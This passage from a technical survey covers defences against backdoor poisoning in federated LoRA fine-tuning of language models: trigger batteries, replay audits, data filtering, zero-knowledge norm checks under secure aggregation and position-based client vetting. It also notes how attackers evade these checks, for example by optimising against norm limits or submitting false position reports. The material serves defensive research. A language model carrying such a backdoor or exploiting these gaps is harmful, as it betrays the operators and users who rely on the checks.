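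Clients in federated training start from the same factors, which would remove the variation that hid the signal in the larger model, but differences in their data would add new variation. No one appears to have tested the scan in that setting.

Averaging dilutes an attacker's contribution, so in early rounds the shared model may contain the kind of weak backdoor that the battery tends to miss. The server should therefore repeat the test throughout training and look for rising values. It also has to recognise the attacker's output when it appears, which is easy for a classifier with two possible answers but much harder for a model that writes free text. With 60 prompts and 21 phrases, one test takes 1,260 runs of the model.

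### Replaying a client's training

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OPFL*, check how a client produced its update. Their system assumes that the client takes one training step per round and submits the resulting gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that the step calls for. A check proceeds as follows:

1. Before training, the client publishes a hash of its training examples, so it can't replace them later.
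2. After each step, it publishes a hash of its gradient.
3. Only then does the system choose which steps to audit, at random.
4. For each chosen step, a committee of computers repeats the calculation using secure multi-party computation, which lets them work jointly on data that none of them can read.
5. The committee rejects the gradient if it differs too much from its own.

The client and the committee use different number formats, so their gradients never match exactly. As with Freivalds' check, the system needs a tolerance calibrated on honest work. To set the limits, Su and colleagues record the differences at 21 percentiles of the gradient's entries and the largest single difference, then multiply the highest values by a safety factor such as 3 or 4. Limits based on 20 honest steps rejected up to 32% of other honest steps, while limits based on 100 steps rejected none.

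The tests covered a small image classifier and two language models, BERT-Base and a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Both language models used LoRA on their last two layers. The attackers reused old gradients, reversed them, amplified them or calculated them from false labels. No attack succeeded, and the check rejected no honest step. Attackers that knew the limits and optimised against them also failed every time. When similar attackers optimised against an ordinary norm bound, they succeeded in up to 90.5% of cases on the image classifier, 33.5% on BERT and 7% on Qwen3.

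These results assume that the committee audits every step. If it audits a fraction p of them, it catches at least one of n fabricated steps with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Gradient Assembly Poisoning needed 42 rounds on LLaMA-13B. If each round counts as one step, auditing 1% of steps would give a 34% chance of catching a given attacker at least once over those rounds, and auditing 10% would raise this to 99%. As a deterrent, Su and colleagues also have each client pay a deposit, which it loses if it fails an audit. They calculate the deposit from the computation that a lazy client would save by skipping steps, but the value of a successful backdoor is much harder to estimate.

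Auditing 1% of 5,000 steps took 19.5 seconds, compared with 1,920 seconds for all of them. These times are for a network of about 62,000 parameters with one example per step, and the time for a model with billions of parameters remains unmeasured. Federated LoRA clients also usually take many steps per round, and they would have to commit to each one.

The audit doesn't cover honest training on poisoned data. It catches a client that commits to correct labels and then trains on false ones, but a client that commits to false labels from the start passes. Replaying therefore limits a malicious client to attacks it can carry out through its choice of data. Lycklama and colleagues found that attackers gained little by manipulating weights directly when a norm bound was in place, so replaying may remove little of the danger if there is already such a bound.

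### Filtering the data before training

*ProtegoFed* addresses the case that replaying leaves open, in which honest clients unknowingly hold poisoned examples. Each client checks its own data once, before training. It calculates the gradient each example would produce and converts that gradient to frequency components. A backdoor links many inputs to a single output, and models learn this simple pattern faster than ordinary tasks, mostly through the low-frequency components. Poisoned examples therefore tend to form a separate cluster.

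A client with little data, or with mostly poisoned data, may misjudge which cluster is poisoned. Clients therefore send the server the centres of their clusters, but not the examples, and the server groups these centres to guide every client's filtering. Comparing clients matters because a client filtering alone can miss many poisoned examples. When ten clients each ran an earlier filter on their own data, 10% of which was poisoned, the filter found only 47% to 79% of the poisoned examples. In the worst case, the backdoor still worked on 92% of triggered inputs.

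With the shared comparison, clients found 92% to 100% of poisoned examples across four datasets, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. If a tenth of the data is poisoned and the filter misses 8% of the poisoned examples, less than 1% of the remaining data is poisoned, which is below the 2% at which scattered poison became effective in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

The method needs no clean reference data, but it relies on clients to run the filter honestly. A malicious client can skip the filter or send false cluster centres, which might also mislead other clients. The paper therefore recommends combining the method with defences against malicious clients. It would also fit well with replaying. Clients could filter their data, then commit to what is left and train on it. The audit would confirm that a client trained on the committed data, but not that it had filtered the data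 properly.

### An order of checks for one round

The following order combines these checks with the measurements from earlier sections, and no one has tested it as a whole. It assumes that clients have filtered and committed to their data, and that the server has set its limits using trusted training runs. The figures are for ten clients with 64 adapted matrices each, at the dimensions of the running example. The checks go from least to most computation, except for stage 5, which has to wait for the average.

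1. Confirm that every matrix has the right shape and contains only finite numbers, and cap the example counts that clients report. This takes one pass over 84 million numbers. It rules out malformed uploads and clients that exaggerate their weight.
2. Limit the distance of each A and B from the broadcast factors, which takes another 84 million multiply-adds. This rules out large refactorisations, such as reversing the signs of both factors.
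3. Measure the norm and largest singular value of each client's change in AB, and shrink any change that exceeds its limit. This takes about 5 billion multiply-adds and rules out attacks that depend on one greatly enlarged update.
4. Compare the directions of these changes between clients, which takes about 9 billion multiply-adds. This can expose several attackers that submit similar updates, but is unreliable against a single one.
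5. Combine the updates and measure the result against both the last shared product and the starting model. This takes under a billion multiply-adds. It rules out oversized cross terms and any gradual drift that exceeds the total limit.
6. Run the held-out tests and the trigger battery on the combined model. With a seven-billion-parameter model and 50 tokens per prompt, the battery alone takes about 50,000 times as much arithmetic as stage 4. This stage can detect damage to the behaviour it tests and backdoors whose triggers resemble the phrases in the battery.
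7. Replay randomly chosen training steps. This exposes fabricated updates with a probability that depends on the audit rate.
8. Broadcast the new factors only if they pass every stage. If stage 6 fails, keep the old factors and repeat the test without each client in turn to look for the one responsible.

A client that trains normally on data with a rare trigger can pass every stage except possibly the sixth. If the client is honest, the data filter may also remove the backdoor. If it is malicious, it can skip the filter, and the server will then catch the backdoor only if it chose the right phrases for the battery.

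The server shouldn't exclude a client based on stage 4 alone. With two attackers among ten clients and FedGraph's false-alarm rate of 7%, it would exclude an honest client in roughly every second round, and clients with unusual data may be the most likely to be wrongly excluded. The server could instead use the flags from stages 3 and 4 to choose additional steps to replay. It should still sample the other clients at random, because an attacker that avoids those flags would otherwise never be audited.

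## Checking products when the server cannot see the factors

Most of the checks described so far require the server to see each client's A and B. Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the sums of these factors across clients, so it can't compute the norm of any one client's AB. Each client has to prove that the norm of its hidden update is within the limit, which is harder for LoRA than for ordinary updates.

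### What secure aggregation hides

Operators use secure aggregation because updates can reveal the clients' training data. A common method adds random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose two clients want to send 4 and 3, and they agree on a secret random number, 57. The first uploads 4 + 57 = 61 and the second uploads 3 − 57 = −54. The server can't recover either original number, but the uploads add up to 7. In practice, the clients do this arithmetic modulo a large number and mask every entry of A and B.

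From the two sums, the server can still compute the product of the averaged factors, measure its norm and test the resulting model. It can't compare clients with one another, shrink one client's update, or rerun a failed test leaving out one client at a time. A malicious client could therefore spoil round after round without the server identifying it.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the client fixes a value without revealing it and can't change it afterwards. A Pedersen commitment to a number x is

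gˣhʳ,

where r is a secret random number. The public values g and h belong to a mathematical group in which computing powers is easy but reversing them is impractical. Multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside them, so commitments to 4 and 3 give a commitment to 7. The server can carry out this multiplication without opening either one.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the server that a statement about hidden values is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a client wants to prove that it knows the secret r behind a public value z = gʳ:

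1. The client picks a random number t and sends gᵗ.
2. The server replies with a random number c.
3. The client returns s = t + cr.
4. The server checks that gˢ equals gᵗzᶜ.

A client that doesn't know r can pass only by guessing c in advance, and s doesn't reveal r because t is random. As with Freivalds' check, the random challenge has to come after the prover has fixed its claim.

Similar proofs can show that one hidden number is the square of another, or that a hidden number lies in a given range. For example, to prove that x is between 0 and 15, a client can commit to each of the four binary digits of x and prove that each is 0 or 1. The server then combines the four commitments with weights 1, 2, 4 and 8 and checks that the result matches the commitment to x.

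### RiseFL's probabilistic norm check

RiseFL, a system introduced by Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, is the closest relative of a Freivalds-style test for hidden updates. It treats each client's update as one long vector u and tests whether its norm exceeds a bound, here called b. A round proceeds as follows:

1. Each client commits to every entry of u, using one secret random number for all of them. It splits this number into shares and sends them to the other clients in encrypted form.
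2. The server publishes a random value. Everyone hashes it with the clients' public keys to generate the same n random vectors, with entries drawn from a normal distribution.
3. Each client computes the inner product of u with every random vector and commits to the results.
4. It proves that these results match the committed update and that their squares add up to no more than a threshold.
5. The server excludes clients whose proofs fail. The remaining clients combine their shares so that the server can recover the sum of the accepted updates, but no individual one.

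The hash in step 2 protects the clients by preventing the server from choosing the vectors freely. Otherwise, the server might send (1, 0, …, 0) repeatedly and learn the range of the first entry of u. Because the arithmetic is modulo a prime, each client also proves that its inner products are small enough not to wrap around when squared.

The test uses the fact that the inner product of u with a random standard normal vector is a normal variable with standard deviation ‖u‖. The sum of n squared inner products, divided by ‖u‖², therefore follows a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom. Its mean is n and its relative standard deviation is √(2/n), or 4.5% for 1,000 vectors. Measuring a vector's size this way takes many more probes than Freivalds' check, which can expose a wrong product with a few because it tests only equality.

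Zhu and colleagues set the threshold so that an honest client exactly at the bound fails with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. With 1,000 vectors, the threshold is about 1,702b², while the sum for such a client averages 1,000b². An oversized update can therefore pass if its sum stays below the threshold. The table's values are calculated from the chi-square formula.

| Norm of the update | Chance of passing with 1,000 vectors |
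|---|---|
| 1.2b | 99.99% |
| 1.3b | 57% |
| 1.4b | 0.1% |
| 1.5b | about one in a billion |

An attacker gains little from this. If it chooses the norm that maximises its expected contribution, counting a rejected update as zero, that contribution is 1.24b with 1,000 vectors and 1.08b with 9,000. The operator can compensate by lowering the bound. In the version they published in 2024, Zhu and colleagues also warn that norm bounds are "not a silver bullet", since backdoors aimed at rare inputs can still succeed.

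RiseFL also uses the principle of Freivalds' check directly. The client and the server must each verify about a thousand equations between committed values. They combine all the equations with random weights and test the result once. A false equation goes undetected with probability 1/p, where p is the prime, and the single test needs far fewer of the slow group operations than testing each equation separately.

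### What hidden norm checks cost

Zhu and colleagues compared RiseFL with three earlier systems. EIFFeL, from 2022, splits every entry of an update into shares and has the clients verify one another's proofs. RoFL, which Lycklama and colleagues used to test norm bounds, and ACORN, from 2023, both prove the norm exactly. The table shows the resources needed for one round with 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, on a single thread of a laptop processor.

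| System | Time per client | Server time | Traffic per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 1,536 s | 19 s | 12,500 MB |
| RoFL | 502 s | 8,563 s | 37 MB |
| ACORN | 261 s | 5,091 s | 0.3 MB |
| RiseFL | 9.3 s | 219 s | 3.5 MB |

Zhu and colleagues tested their own reimplementation of EIFFeL because the original code was not public. At one million parameters, RiseFL took 79 seconds per client and 22 minutes on the server, while the other three systems ran out of memory.

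The more recent *AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025) splits each update between two servers, which together check its norm without either seeing the update. With ten clients and 300,000 parameters, a round took 5.6 seconds and 2.4 gigabytes of traffic in the version that assumes no server colludes with a client. Protecting against such collusion raised this to 85 seconds and 97 gigabytes. The comparison with RiseFL is loose because AlphaFL needs a second, independently run server and the tests used different hardware.

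In the running example, a client with 64 adapted matrices sends 8.4 million numbers. If RiseFL's running time on the client grows in proportion to the number of parameters, proving a bound on the factors would take each client about 11 minutes per round on the same laptop. Committing to the entries of all 64 products instead would take about a day.

### Why LoRA products are harder to check

RiseFL relies on inner products that are linear in the hidden update, so the server can derive commitments to them from the commitments it already has. The squared norm of AB is not linear. Written out, it is

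‖AB‖²_F = Σ_p Σ_q (Σ_i A_ip A_iq)(Σ_j B_pj B_qj),

where p and q run over the r inner dimensions. Every term multiplies two hidden entries of A by two hidden entries of B, which makes this a polynomial of degree four. Commitments can be added without the client's help, but each multiplication of hidden values needs a proof. Proving the Gram matrices directly involves up to 2.1 million such multiplications per adapted matrix.

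Using random vectors on both sides would reduce this number. If w and x have independent standard normal entries, the average of (wᵀABx)² is ‖AB‖²_F. Since wᵀA and Bx are linear in the factors, the server can derive commitments to the r entries of each. The client then has to prove only r multiplications to obtain wᵀABx. At rank 16, a thousand pairs of vectors would require 16,000 multiplications, plus those needed for the squares.

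The drawback is that this test is less precise. If AB has rank one, wᵀABx equals the norm of AB times the product of two independent normal variables, which takes extreme values much more often than a single normal variable. A threshold that protected honest clients as strongly as RiseFL's would let a rank-one update whose norm is three times the bound pass about 80% of the time. The threshold could be lower if the server accepted occasional false alarms. No published system appears to use this method.

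Limiting the factors is simpler. RiseFL can test how far a hidden vector is from a public one, so clients could prove that their A and B are close to the broadcast factors. By the bounds derived earlier, this also limits each client's change in AB and the cross terms. FFA-LoRA is easier still, because a suitable fixed B makes the norm of AB equal to the norm of A, so RiseFL's test applies to A without modification.

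### Adding up hidden products

Secure aggregation also prevents most exact aggregation methods from working, because the sum of the products can't be recovered from the summed factors. Take two clients with scalar factors:

| Client 1 (A, B) | Client 2 (A, B) | Sum of A | Sum of B | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The server receives 3 and 4 in both cases, so it cannot determine from those sums whether the answer is 7 or 5. Clients could instead send their full products through secure aggregation, but each upload would be 128 times larger in the running example. FFA-LoRA again avoids this problem because only A needs averaging.

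*SecLoRA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses functional encryption, in which a special key reveals the result of a chosen calculation on encrypted data but not the data itself. Clients encrypt A with one procedure and B with another. The server can pair any ciphertext from the first procedure with any from the second, and a key reveals the inner product of their contents. The server can therefore recover a sum of matrix products, because each entry of the sum is the inner product of a row of the clients' A matrices, placed side by side, and a column of their B matrices, stacked vertically.

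The result is exact, and the traffic grows linearly, as in ordinary LoRA. SecLoRA also needs no trusted party to issue keys. *VFEFL* (2025) describes an earlier scheme that works without a trusted party by having the clients jointly generate random matrices that add up to zero. Each client keeps one matrix as part of its secret key. Li, Zhang and colleagues consider SecLoRA practical for federations of organisations rather than phones. The server would still have to recover 16.8 million inner products for each matrix in the running example.

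Exact aggregation removes the cross terms, but it doesn't limit what each client contributes. A server using SecLoRA would obtain the exact sum of the products, including any from malicious clients, and would need a separate proof to limit each client's contribution.

### Proving the whole fine-tuning computation

A client can also prove that its factors came from the prescribed training. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, presented in February 2026) does this for LoRA with zero-knowledge proofs that cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the update of A and B. The proofs hide the model's weights and the training data.

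Matrix multiplications make up much of this computation, and VeriLoRA verifies them with a method related to Freivalds' check. It represents each matrix as a polynomial and tests the claimed product at a random point, which amounts to multiplying both sides by random vectors. Operations such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, don't reduce to additions and multiplications, so the client proves that the operation's inputs and outputs match entries in a public table.

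*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system that also combines the proofs of many steps into one. The client first publishes a commitment to its dataset and training settings. The final proof shows that every batch came from that dataset and that training followed those settings.

| | Liao and colleagues | Akgül and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models or ranks tested | Six models, 3 to 13 billion parameters | Ranks 8 and 16 |
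| Proving time per training step | 122–249 s | 17–31 s |
| Verification time | 1.9–3.7 s per step | 0.18 s for a complete run |
| Data to send or store | 136–233 MB of commitments | 4.1 MB proof for a complete run |

Liao and colleagues timed training steps on a single example, using one A100 graphics processor. For the three-billion-parameter model, an ordinary step took 0.89 seconds, so proving it took about 137 times as long. The paper describes the slowdown as roughly three orders of magnitude, but by these figures it is closer to two. Committing to the weights took another 156 seconds. A client that trained for 100 such steps per round would spend about a minute and a half training and nearly three and a half hours proving the steps.

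The figures from Akgül and colleagues are harder to interpret because their proving time nearly doubles between rank 8 and rank 16. Most of the arithmetic in a training step goes into passing data through the frozen model, which is the same size at any rank, so the time to prove a whole step should depend much less on the rank. In VeriLoRA, proving the update of A and B takes a fraction of a second. Even at 17 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take almost two days. Training in the fixed-point arithmetic that the proofs require also raised perplexity by 2% to 3%.

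Both systems prove that the stated computation was run on the committed data. That would rule out deliberate refactorisation and Gradient Assembly Poisoning, whose factors come from a separate optimisation instead of the prescribed training. But the committed data may itself be poisoned, and a backdoored update trained on it would have a valid proof, just as it would pass a replay audit. Akgül and colleagues' proofs can enforce quotas on categories of data, such as medical examples, but can't show that the category labels are accurate.

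With secure aggregation, the server also needs proof that the factors in the sum are the ones the training proof covers, because a client could otherwise prove one update and submit a different one.

### Vetting clients from a list of positions

Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris (2026), in *INDEXGUARD*, try to find poisoned updates from much less information. Their method works before secure aggregation begins:

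1. Each client trains its adapter and finds the entries of A and B that changed most.
2. It sends the server the positions of these entries, but not their values.
3. The server measures what share of positions each pair of clients has in common, and groups similar clients.
4. It excludes any group that is unusually close-knit, unless that group is the largest.
5. The remaining clients send their updates through secure aggregation.

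Clients training on the same trigger are expected to change more of the same entries than honest clients with varied data, but the differences can be small. In one example with nine attackers among 30 clients, pairs of attackers shared 28% to 41% of their positions, pairs of honest clients shared 24% to 33%, and mixed pairs shared 20% to 29%.

The groups still separated well in tests where six of the 30 clients were attackers and each attacker poisoned 5% of its data. The method classified at least 98% of clients correctly for four kinds of trigger on two text-classification tasks. The attack success rate approached 100% without the method and stayed low with it. However, accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 92.1% to 89.5% in one experiment and from 69.0% to 65.1% in another, partly because excluding clients also removed their data.

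These results depend on truthful reports. Detection accuracy fell to 71% when attackers drew only 10% of the differing positions from the poisoned update and the rest from positions typical of an honest one. If this test also had six attackers among 30 clients, flagging nobody would have been 80% accurate. Dogani and colleagues argue that such attackers have to accept a weaker backdoor, with a success rate of 55% after ten rounds, compared with 82% for those whose reports were easy to detect. But the basic protocol doesn't check that the report matches the update, so a client could report the positions from a clean training run and submit a fully poisoned update. The paper therefore proposes zero-knowledge proofs for stricter deployments, which would bring back some of the overhead described above.

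The method also works only if attackers are a minority, and a lone attacker could escape detection because the method can't measure closeness within a group of one. It is better suited to honest clients that unknowingly hold poisoned data with the same trigger, because they have no reason to misreport. Proofs of training miss this case, so the two methods could complement each other.
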